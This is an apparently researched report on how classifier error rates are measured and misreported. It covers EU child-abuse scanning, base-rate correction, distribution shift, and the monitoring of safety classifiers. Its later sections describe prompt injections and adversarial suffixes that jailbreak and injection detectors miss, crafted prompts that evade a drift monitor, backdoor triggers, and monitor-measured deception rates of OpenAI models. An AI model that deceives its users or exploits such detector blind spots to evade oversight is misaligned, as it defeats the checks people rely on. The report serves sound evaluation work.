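EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, cites the journalist Alexander Fanta in its *Submission to the European Commission's post-adoption consultation* (2024). Fanta reported that the classifier misses one in five illegal items at this precision setting, which is a recall of 80 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, an illegal image is 800 times as likely to be flagged as a legal one. A precision of 99 percent means the odds that a flagged image is illegal are 99 to 1, so the odds before the flag must be 99 / 800, or about 1 to 8. The precision and false positive rate are therefore consistent only if about 11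 percent of the images are illegal.

If 11,000 of 100,000 images are illegal, the classifier flags 8,800 of them and 89 of the 89,000 legal ones. That makes 8,800 of its 8,889 flags right, or 99 percent. Even if the classifier caught every illegal image, about 9 percent of the images would have to be illegal for its flags to be right that often. A test set could well have such a mix, and both rates could be accurate for it, but the Commission doesn't describe the data behind them.

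Illegal images are far rarer than that in ordinary traffic. In both years, Microsoft identified CSAM in 2.7 of every million items it processed. The true base rate may be higher, because hash matching can't find new material. At a base rate of 2.7 in a million, a classifier with 80 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 2,160 correct flags and a million wrong ones for every billion items, a precision of 0.2 percent. If illegal items were a hundred times as common, precision would still be only 18 percent. To reach 99 percent precision at Microsoft's rate, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 46 million legal items.

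A low base rate matters much less for hash matching, if its false positive rate is as low as the Commission reports. For PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool, the Commission gives a rate of at most 1 in 50 billion, citing congressional testimony by Hany Farid, who developed the tool. At that rate, the 9.6 billion items Microsoft processed in 2024 would produce about 0.2 wrong flags, compared with more than 26,000 items identified as CSAM.

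A correct match can still be a wrong flag if the original image was not illegal. The European Commission's earlier report on the same law, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), suggests that some flagged material fails human review because the EU has no common database of confirmed fingerprints, or because legal definitions differ between the EU and the United States. A test of how reliably a tool recognises copies would not count such errors.

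### Four error ratios that measure different things

Under the 2021 law, providers were to report the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their technologies. The Commission's 2025 report lists the ratios in one table, where those for 2024 range from 0 percent for LinkedIn to 13 percent for Yubo, a social app. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a ratio. The table below shows how the other four providers calculated theirs, along with the outcome of users' complaints, which comes from another part of the report.

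| Provider | Error ratio, 2024 | How the provider calculated it | Successful complaints, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm (10), divided by all flagged items (1,834) | 19 of 216 (8.8%) |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal (1,800), divided by all items Meta acted on (1.5 million) | 1,800 of 76,900 (2.3%) |
| LinkedIn | 0% | Account restrictions reversed (0), divided by appeals against restrictions (0) | 1 complaint, no outcome given |
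| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action, divided by all cases flagged as grooming | 0 of 31 (0%) |

Google's ratio is the share of flags that are wrong, so it corresponds to a precision of about 99.5 percent. It applies only to hash matching, not to the classifier Google also uses to look for new material.

Meta's ratio counts a wrong flag only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed about 5 percent of the items, and nobody knows how many of the other 95 percent Meta had flagged wrongly. If Meta was wrong about those as often as about the appealed items, the ratio would be 2.3 percent, about twenty times the published 0.12 percent. The real share may well be lower than 2.3 percent, since people have more reason to appeal when a flag is wrong. The published figure is a minimum if Meta restores only items that it had flagged wrongly.

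LinkedIn's 0 percent is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it provides no evidence about errors. The report lists one complaint elsewhere, but the calculation does not include it, perhaps because it did not concern an account restriction.

Yubo's ratio, like Google's, is a share of flags that people did not confirm. But Yubo has the much harder task of judging whether a conversation is grooming, while Google's hash matching looks for copies of known images. The gap between 13 and 0.54 percent therefore doesn't show that Google's technology is better or that Yubo's moderators are less careful. Yubo's ratio was 20 percent in 2023.

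How the companies rank on errors depends on the measure. Yubo has the most errors by the published ratios, followed by Google and Meta. Google has the most by the share of complaints that succeeded, followed by Meta, and Yubo has none. Neither order is a sound ranking, because even the complaints differ, with Google's concerning suspended accounts and Meta's concerning individual items.

Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. Google's error figure was 0 percent for 2022 in the Commission's 2023 report and 1.14 percent for 2023 in the 2025 report. This does not necessarily mean that the technology got worse, because Google counted suspended accounts that it reinstated after an appeal for the first figure and flags that reviewers did not confirm for the second.

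None of the four ratios is a false positive rate in the statistical sense, because calculating one would require the number of legal items each provider scanned. Google, Meta and Yubo did not give the Commission any volumes. The ratios also contain no information about recall, since they leave out everything the tools missed.

The Commission acknowledges much of this. It explains in its table how each figure was calculated and warns that the providers' data may not be comparable. It adds that providers gave combined figures for all their technologies, and that none used the standard reporting form it issued in November 2024. The providers argued that the form came too late in the reporting period. In the 2023 report, the Commission also conceded that the number of successful appeals may not match the number of false positives in the statistical sense.

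The Commission also explains one figure well. Yubo reported an "accuracy rate" of 87 percent for grooming detection, and the Commission specifies that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 cases flagged as suspected grooming. The figure is therefore a precision. In the next sentence, however, the Commission cites research in which grooming detectors reached an "accuracy" of 92 percent. According to a footnote, this is the share of all predictions that were correct, including conversations the detectors rightly left alone, so the two figures are not comparable even though both are called accuracy.

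### EDRi's criticism

EDRi wrote its submission in February 2024, in response to the Commission's first report and a proposal to extend the temporary law. It called the number of accounts reinstated after complaints a crude measure of a technology's accuracy. It also objected that the Commission had repeated the developers' figures for PhotoDNA and Thorn's classifier without independent verification. It considered the figure for Thorn's classifier deeply misleading without the one-in-five miss rate.

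EDRi's main evidence came from LinkedIn. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers checked 75 files that its tools had flagged as possible CSAM, and confirmed 31. EDRi concluded that the "actual false-positive error rate" was 59 percent, and that the tools therefore could not be 99.9 percent accurate.

The LinkedIn figures rule out a precision of 99 percent for LinkedIn's tools in that period. At that precision, fewer than one of the 75 files should have been flagged wrongly, but 44 were. However, EDRi confuses 59 percent, the share of flags that were wrong, with the false positive rate, as the Commission does with Thorn's precision. EDRi also attributes 99.9 percent precision to Thorn, but the Commission's report gives 99 percent.

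The false positive rate can be estimated from the same report because LinkedIn was the only provider to give the volume of EU content it scanned, about 8 million images and videos in that period. If the 75 files were everything its tools flagged, the tools wrongly flagged 44 of 8 million items, or about 1 in 180,000, which is far below 0.1 percent. LinkedIn's tools could have a very low false positive rate even though most of their flags were wrong, because illegal files were so rare. These figures aren't a direct test of Thorn's classifier, since the Commission doesn't list it among the tools LinkedIn used.

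EDRi's broader complaint was about the Commission's conclusions. The Commission had found the data insufficient to judge whether the law was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion into private messages. Yet it wrote that the law appeared to be effective and that there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate.

The 2025 report meets some of these objections. It now bases the error ratios for Google and Yubo on human review instead of appeals. It explains that a provider that reduces wrong flags will usually miss more illegal material, and it mentions a false negative rate for Thorn's classifier without giving a number. But it keeps the sentence that equates 99 percent precision with a 0.1 percent false positive rate, as well as the "no indications" conclusion. The Commission also defends voluntary scanning on other grounds, citing thousands of children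 identified and millions of images and videos removed from circulation, while acknowledging that the data on victims and convictions are incomplete.

### The law as of December 2026

The temporary law lapsed on 3 April 2026, eight days after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*). A new version reached Parliament in July. Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the law, reports 314 votes against it and 276 in favour (*EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, 2026). The vote did not stop it because rejection at this stage required an absolute majority of 360 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). Parliament did adopt an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and recipient can read.

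The member states approved the amended text on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The new law allows providers to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

Negotiations on a permanent law began in December 2025 and continue. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), one open question is whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming as well as known images. Detecting new material or grooming depends on classifiers, and the published evidence on errors is thinnest for them. Another open question is whether detection should have specific targets and a judge's approval. If suspicions are well founded, scanning only people already under suspicion would raise the base rate, so a larger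 share of the same classifier's flags would be right.

Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Parliament's negotiators want to replace voluntary scanning of everyone with mandatory detection orders aimed at suspects. The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, would also remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will.

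## What happens when the data change

Developers use particular data to measure a classifier's calibration and error rates and to choose its threshold. Distribution shift is any difference between those data and the data the classifier is later used on. The changes in the table can cause it, and they often happen together.

| What changes | Example | Correction without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Jailbreak attempts fall from 5 percent of prompts to 1 percent but look the same as before | Possible |
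| The inputs | A chatbot built for office work attracts programmers | Partial: harmless examples are enough to reset the false positive rate, but not to measure recall |
| The meaning of the label | A company rewrites its policy on self-harm | Impossible: people have to label items under the new policy |
| People's behavior | Users share a new jailbreak that detectors miss | Partial: a detector can sometimes keep up with gradual change by learning from its own verdicts |

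### Correcting for a new base rate

A calibrated score depends on the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. If harm is rarer in the new data, the same score means a lower chance of harm. The correction is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in the new data / odds of harm in the old data)

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the items are harmful, and it gives an item a score of 0.9. In that data, the odds that an item with this score is harmful are 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm were 1 to 1 in that data, but they are 1 to 99 on a service where 1 percent of items are harmful. The new odds for the item are therefore 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12 (about 8 percent). The table shows the same correction for other scores.

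| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Chance of harm where 1 percent of items are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

The correction keeps the items in the same order. It is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −ln 99 ≈ −4.6, but it needs no labels because the base rates determine b.

Correcting scores for a new base rate requires an assumption that *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls label shift, in which the base rate changes but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. The paper's motivating case is medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common and still cause the same symptoms. Safety data often violate this assumption. If the harmless items in a test set are simple questions, but real users also write crime fiction, harmless items will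 score higher on the service than in the test. An item scoring 0.9 would then have a less than 8 percent chance of being harmful.

Errors in the original calibration also carry over to the corrected figure. If only 80 percent of the items scoring 0.9 were harmful in the original data, where half of all items were harmful, the corrected figure should be about 4 percent instead of 8.

A company that doesn't know its new base rate can estimate it from unlabelled data under the same assumption. One method starts from the flagged share, which consists of right flags and wrong flags:

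base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The detector in the earlier example has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, so if it flags 2.88 percent of conversations, the estimated base rate is 1 percent. Lipton and colleagues prove that a general version of this estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows, even if the classifier is inaccurate or uncalibrated. But when harm is rare, a small change in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If 0.1 percent of conversations were harmful and the false positive rate had risen unnoticed to 2.5 percent, the estimate would be 0.67 percent, nearly seven times the true rate.

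Another method estimates the base rate from the scores themselves. It starts with a guess, corrects every score for that guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose a classifier calibrated on data in which half the items are harmful gives only the scores 0.9 and 0.1, and 10.8 percent of the new items score 0.9. If the first guess is 50 percent, the next three are 18.6, 9.5 and 6.3 percent, and the guesses eventually settle at 1 percent.

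This method needs calibrated scores (*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, 2026). In experiments in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), recalibrating a classifier and then applying the method worked better than retraining the classifier for the new base rate.

### When the inputs change

New kinds of input can make a classifier worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, and correcting for the base rate can't fix that. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. The detectors were small classifiers that took as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. With one of the language models, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested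 the detector on it.

Part of the problem was that most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by learning, for example, that text formatted like a company's emails is harmless. A separate classifier, using features derived from the activations, correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. The 0.912 figure is a better indication of how a detector will perform with unfamiliar users.

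In other cases, the scores shift but the ranking stays mostly correct. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off in a language model. The detector's score is the share of a smaller model's suggested tokens that the main model accepts, and a low share is suspicious. On harmless requests, the average share was about 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries. A threshold chosen on mathematics problems would flag too many summaries, even though the detector still ranked most triggered responses as more suspicious than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.874 for summaries and at least 0.965 for the three other tasks.

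Evaluators face changed inputs too, since their error rates can differ between the models they grade.

### Thresholds on real users' prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how well thresholds set on curated prompts work on prompts from real users. They tested five jailbreak detectors with four language models. For each combination, they used 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold that should flag 5 percent of harmless prompts. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

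The detector MTK had a false positive rate between 11.6 and 27.2 percent on the real prompts. At those rates, it would wrongly flag 11,600 to 27,200 of every 100,000 harmless prompts, instead of the intended 5,000. The researchers then reset the threshold using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

| Language model | MTK's false positive rate, threshold from curated prompts | False positive rate, threshold from real prompts | Jailbreak prompts detected after the reset |
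|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

The small number of calibration prompts does not explain the excess. The researchers calculated that chance alone could raise the false positive rate to about 9 percent, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts also produced fewer false positives for MTK. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations had false positive rates above 5 percent.

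Resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate back down but also lowered recall. Averaged over twelve jailbreak families, MTK's recall fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent on Llama 2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 percent on Llama 3. Recall had been high partly because the old threshold was low enough to flag many harmless prompts too.

The reset detector missed some families of attacks almost completely. In one family, an attacker adds a string of text to a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards. MTK caught 0.2 percent of these prompts on Llama 3, although its AUROC for them was 0.918. This can happen if most attack prompts score above about 92 percent of harmless prompts but below the threshold, which only 5 percent of harmless prompts exceed. A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change the detection rate. On Llama 2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4 to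 100 percent when the false positive rate went from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

Catching such attacks without wrongly flagging more prompts requires changing the scores themselves. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and the researchers replaced 200 of these with examples resembling the missed family of attacks. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both that family and the others.

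Thresholds also failed to carry over in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of AI-agent guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The chosen thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. When the requests and the format of the source material changed, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Because both changed at once, the results don't show which caused the extra flags.

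Companies can make resetting routine. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a method that rescales a classifier's scores at every release so that a given score always corresponds to the same false positive rate. The method needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful. However, the rescaled score is not a probability of harm, and recall can still change between releases.

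### Attacks that detectors miss with confidence

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that an AI system will process, such as an email. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of these attacks, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless standalone prompts and used the same threshold for other kinds of text.

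The three detectors missed 14, 1 and 8 percent of jailbreak prompts, which resemble the attacks they were built to catch. They missed 69, 69 and 97 percent of injections that changed the AI system's task without containing anything harmful, such as an instruction inside a document to translate the output. The missed injections scored below 0.01 on average, which, read as a probability, means they were more than 99 percent likely to be harmless. Many were working attacks. When Biswas ran these and other injections on a small open model, 41 percent succeeded, and the detectors had missed between 60 and 97 percent of those.

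The high confidence is partly a result of the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that scored below the threshold had a score close to zero. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that missed attacks scored, on average, at most about half the threshold. A company that sends only uncertain items to human reviewers would not catch these attacks.

The usual expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal the problem. The larger Prompt Guard model had an ECE of 6.2 percent on a test with 60 injection attacks and 778 harmless documents, which looks good by the standards of guard models. For the 60 attacks alone, the ECE was 90.7 percent. The overall ECE hides this because it weights every item equally, and attacks made up only 7.2 percent of the test. Even if the model had given every attack a score of zero, the attacks could have added at most 7.2 percentage points to the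 ECE. If 1 item in 1,000 were an attack, they could add at most 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues also found high calibration errors on jailbreak prompts, which is another reason to examine attacks separately.

The detector's ECE of 90.7 percent on attacks means that it gave them an average score of only 0.093. Biswas describes the detector as severely miscalibrated on attacks, but the figure doesn't establish that, because even a calibrated detector can have a high ECE on one group, here up to 92.8 percent for the attacks. The same applies to Hu's separate figures for harmful and harmless items.

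Resetting the threshold could not make the ProtectAI detector reliable on task-changing injections. Its AUROC was 0.42, so it tended to score these attacks lower than harmless documents. At the original threshold, it flagged 40 percent of harmless documents. Raising the threshold cut that to 1 percent but increased the share of missed attacks from 69 to 99 percent.

Biswas also tried a general-purpose language model as a detector. It missed 80.5 percent of the same injections, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless documents. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. A lower threshold would probably catch more attacks, but Biswas does not report how many. MTK failed almost completely on one family of jailbreaks despite an AUROC of 0.918, which shows that good ranking does not guarantee many detections at a low false positive rate. All the hidden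 injections came from one benchmark, so the miss rates may differ for other attacks.

### People who adapt

Attackers look for inputs that get past safeguards and share the ones that work, so attacks can become harder to detect over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They drew some of the jailbreaks from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and chose popular ones more often to reproduce how jailbreaks spread. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

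The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and are only trying to get past the language model's own safeguards. Attackers who could test their prompts against the detector would probably make it fail faster.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 percent to 0.3 percent without any human labels after the first month. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise each new version and learn from it. The detector would label a completely new attack as harmless and then train on that label.

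The researchers looked for such attacks by combining suspicious prompts with questions already known to be harmful and checking whether a language model answered them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector (4.1 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent), but it found some new kinds that the detector had missed. The researchers needed labelled jailbreaks to measure any of these rates. A company that retrains its detector without new labels may improve it, but can't tell from the detector's own classifications how much harm the detector still misses.

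### When the label changes its meaning

The correct label for a given prompt can change when a company revises its definition of harm, although Piet and colleagues assume it never does. If Meta dropped the first Llama Guard's rule that replies about self-harm must link to health resources, a supportive reply without links would become safe, but the classifier's score for it would stay the same. The classifier's measured precision would therefore fall on the same set of conversations.

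The share of outputs counted as harmful can depend heavily on the definition of harm. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 outputs classified as harmful under HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behavior in language models, and found that only 3 met a stricter definition that required the harm to be actionable. If one report used the first definition and the next used the second, the reported share could fall sharply without any improvement in the model.

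Unlabelled scores contain no information about the new definition. People have to label a sample of items under it before anyone can recalibrate the scores or recalculate the error rates.

### Monitoring for drift

Because labels take time and money, some operators watch for changes in the scores instead. A drift monitor compares recent scores with a reference window, a set of earlier scores that the operator treats as normal. Keeping this window fixed matters because if it moved along with the traffic, the operator could miss a gradual change.

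*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that keeps the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference and compares them with an equal number of recent ones. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of items at or below that score in each set, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95 percent of the reference scores but only 60 percent of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the difference at 0.2 is 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a limit set using streams of ordinary prompts.

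Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of constructed shift. Each test had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts, most of them harmful. The monitor succeeded in 694 tests (86.8 percent), meaning that it raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a comparison stream without a shift. In the other 106 tests it raised a false alarm, either before the shift or on the comparison stream, but it never missed a shift entirely.

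A jump from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones is unusually easy to detect. In a simulation of weaker shifts, about one in five prompts had to be of the new kind before the monitor detected at least 80 percent of the shifts. A rise in harmful conversations from 0.1 to 1 percent would be far too small for the monitor to detect reliably.

Ordinary variety in prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong combined harmless prompts from several sources, including general chat, computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Resetting the monitor's threshold using similarly mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6 percent.

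An alarm shows that the scores have changed. Leong stresses that the tests did not measure lost accuracy. If harmful prompts suddenly became more common and the classifier correctly gave them high scores, the monitor would still raise an alarm. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to label a sample of recent items.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. Leong tested the monitor on 22 prompts crafted to make one classifier score harmful requests as safe. Most received scores similar to those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

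Average confidence can be just as misleading. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied toxicity classifiers that read a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. The researchers added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. The classifiers' AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, but their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The study did not test real updates, and its noise may have been larger than reported. The paper describes the noise as turning the embeddings by about 1 degree, but its formula for random noise implies roughly 30 degrees. Its advice to retrain and retest such classifiers with every update of the language model is still sensible, because an update can change the embeddings the classifiers depend on.

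### What a published figure covers

A published error rate applies to the dataset and date on which it was measured. MTK has a false positive rate of about 5 percent on Dolly prompts with Llama 2, but the same threshold gives 23.6 percent on ToxicChat prompts. Piet and colleagues' detector missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks in early 2023, and by the end of that year this figure was out of date, even though nobody had changed the detector. Meta measured Llama Guard 3's 4 percent false positive rate on English responses in its own test set. Applying that rate to another language, product or year requires evidence that the data are similar, or a new measurement.

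## How flagged items become a headline percentage

The share of items a classifier flags is easily confused with the share that are harmful, but the two are rarely equal because the classifier flags some harmless items and misses some harmful ones. The detector in the earlier example has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent. When 1 percent of conversations are harmful, it flags 2.88 percent, so reporting the flagged share in a headline as the harmful share would nearly triple the true figure.

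When harm is common, the flagged share is too low rather than too high. If half of all conversations were harmful, the same detector would flag only 46 percent of the total. Its false positives and misses cancel out when one conversation in six is harmful. In general, they cancel when the true share equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. The flagged share is too high below that point and too low above it.

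### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. Right flags make up recall × true share of all items, and wrong flags make up false positive rate × (1 − true share). Together they are the flagged share:

flagged share = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true share

Solving for the true share gives:

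true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. It is the same formula used earlier in this report to estimate a new base rate.

The correction works only if the recall and false positive rate apply to the data being measured. A negative result is a warning that they may not, because it means the classifier flagged fewer items than false positives alone should have produced.

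### OpenAI's deception figures

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran a monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and flags responses that misrepresent that reasoning or the model's actions. It flagged about 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and about 4.8 percent of o3's, the older model. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81 percent and its recall at 84 percent.

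The correction requires a false positive rate, which OpenAI does not give. That rate can be calculated from the precision and recall, but only with the base rate of the internal dataset, which OpenAI does not give either. The table shows this report's own calculations of what OpenAI's published figures imply under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the internal dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected share, gpt-5-thinking | Corrected share, o3 | Difference in percentage points |
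|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's false positives are ignored | 0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| 2% of conversations are deceptive | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 3.2 |
| 5% are deceptive | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| 10% are deceptive | 2.2% | below zero | 3.2% | 3.3 |

The last row is impossible as it stands, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of honest responses could not have flagged only 2.1 percent of nearly all-honest traffic. Either less than about 10 percent of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor made fewer mistakes on real traffic than on the dataset. The second is quite possible, since developers often fill test sets with deceptive examples and difficult honest ones. If half the dataset was deceptive, the implied false positive rate would be 20 percent, and the validation figures could not be used to correct the 2.1 percent.

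Multiplying the flagged share by the precision and dividing by the recall gives 2.0 percent for gpt-5-thinking, assuming that precision is 81 percent on real traffic too. That assumption can't hold for both gpt-5-thinking and o3 if the monitor's error rates are the same for both. With a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, precision would be 81 percent for gpt-5-thinking but 92 percent for o3, because o3 deceives more often.

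The correction also changes the ratio between the models' rates. Before correction, o3's rate is 2.3 times that of gpt-5-thinking. After correction, it is 2.6 times as high if 2 percent of the dataset was deceptive and 3.5 times as high if 5 percent was. The difference in percentage points barely changes, because the correction subtracts the same false positive rate from both models' rates.

OpenAI adds that its figures combine minor kinds of deception with more worrying ones. The newer model did worse than o3 in only one category, leaving out citations its instructions required. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

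### From rare flags to a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

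OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small measurement differences can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates may "change materially". In a footnote, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI published no recall or false positive rate for these estimates and did not say whether it had corrected them for errors. If 0.15 percent is the uncorrected share flagged, the true figure could be far lower or higher. The next table, also this reference's own calculation, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction using 800 million weekly users and invented error rates.

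| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | Corrected share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 100% | 0% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.0 million |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 100,000 |

All of these false positive rates would be excellent for a safety classifier, yet moving from 0.05 to 0.14 percent changes the count tenfold. The rates are also per user per week, which makes them harder to achieve than the same rates per message. If one wrong flag is enough to count a user, and each user sends 50 messages a week, a false positive rate of 1 in 50,000 messages would wrongly count about 1 user in 1,000 each week.

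News reports converted the percentages into numbers of people. OpenAI's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cited that number alongside the 0.07 percent. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) gave a figure of about 1.2 million people. Its first sentence kept OpenAI's wording, "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", but its headline dropped "indicators" and "potential". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* likewise included the phrase "possible signs" in its text but not in its title.

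The BMJ's *ChatGPT* (2025) says in its headline that more than a million users show "signs of mental health distress and mania". OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania corresponds to 560,000 users, so the headline figure makes sense only if it includes other kinds of distress. Adding up the categories would not give a reliable total, because some users appear in more than one, according to OpenAI. Weekly counts can't be added up over a year either, since the same person may be in crisis for many weeks.

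OpenAI's post reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this doesn't measure how well OpenAI's system recognises users in crisis. Raicu also cites a warning from Steven Adler, who formerly led safety work at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. OpenAI's post opens with a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fall short of its standards, and outsiders can't check either that figure or the estimates of distress.

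### The precision of "99.9534%"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy. To get this figure before release, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each. An automatic evaluator then labelled the new responses. The estimate is for the model alone, so OpenAI expects its other safeguards to reduce the rate of violations that users see.

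The figure is easier to judge as 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. Even with a perfect evaluator, a sample of 100,000 responses would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33 to 60 violations per 100,000, or 99.940 to 99.967 percent, so chance alone would make most of the figure's decimal places meaningless. OpenAI would have needed about 7 billion responses to estimate the fourth decimal place reliably.

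OpenAI later checked its forecasts against real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts before looking at the results.

| Harassment policy | Violations per 100,000 responses | Share without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| System card, March 2026 | 46.6 | 99.9534% |
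| Revised forecast | 36.5 | 99.9635% |
| Measured after release | 63.4 | 99.9366% |

The measured rate of violations was 36 percent higher than the rate in the system card and 74 percent higher than the revised forecast, although the three percentages look almost identical. The previous model's rate, 56.0, would have been a better forecast than either the system card's rate or the revised forecast. The simulation beat the simple method of reusing the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better.

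The simulation was more useful for predicting large changes. Over three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, compared with 7 for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. This fits the estimates' purpose, which OpenAI describes in the system card as primarily to check for worrying deteriorations.

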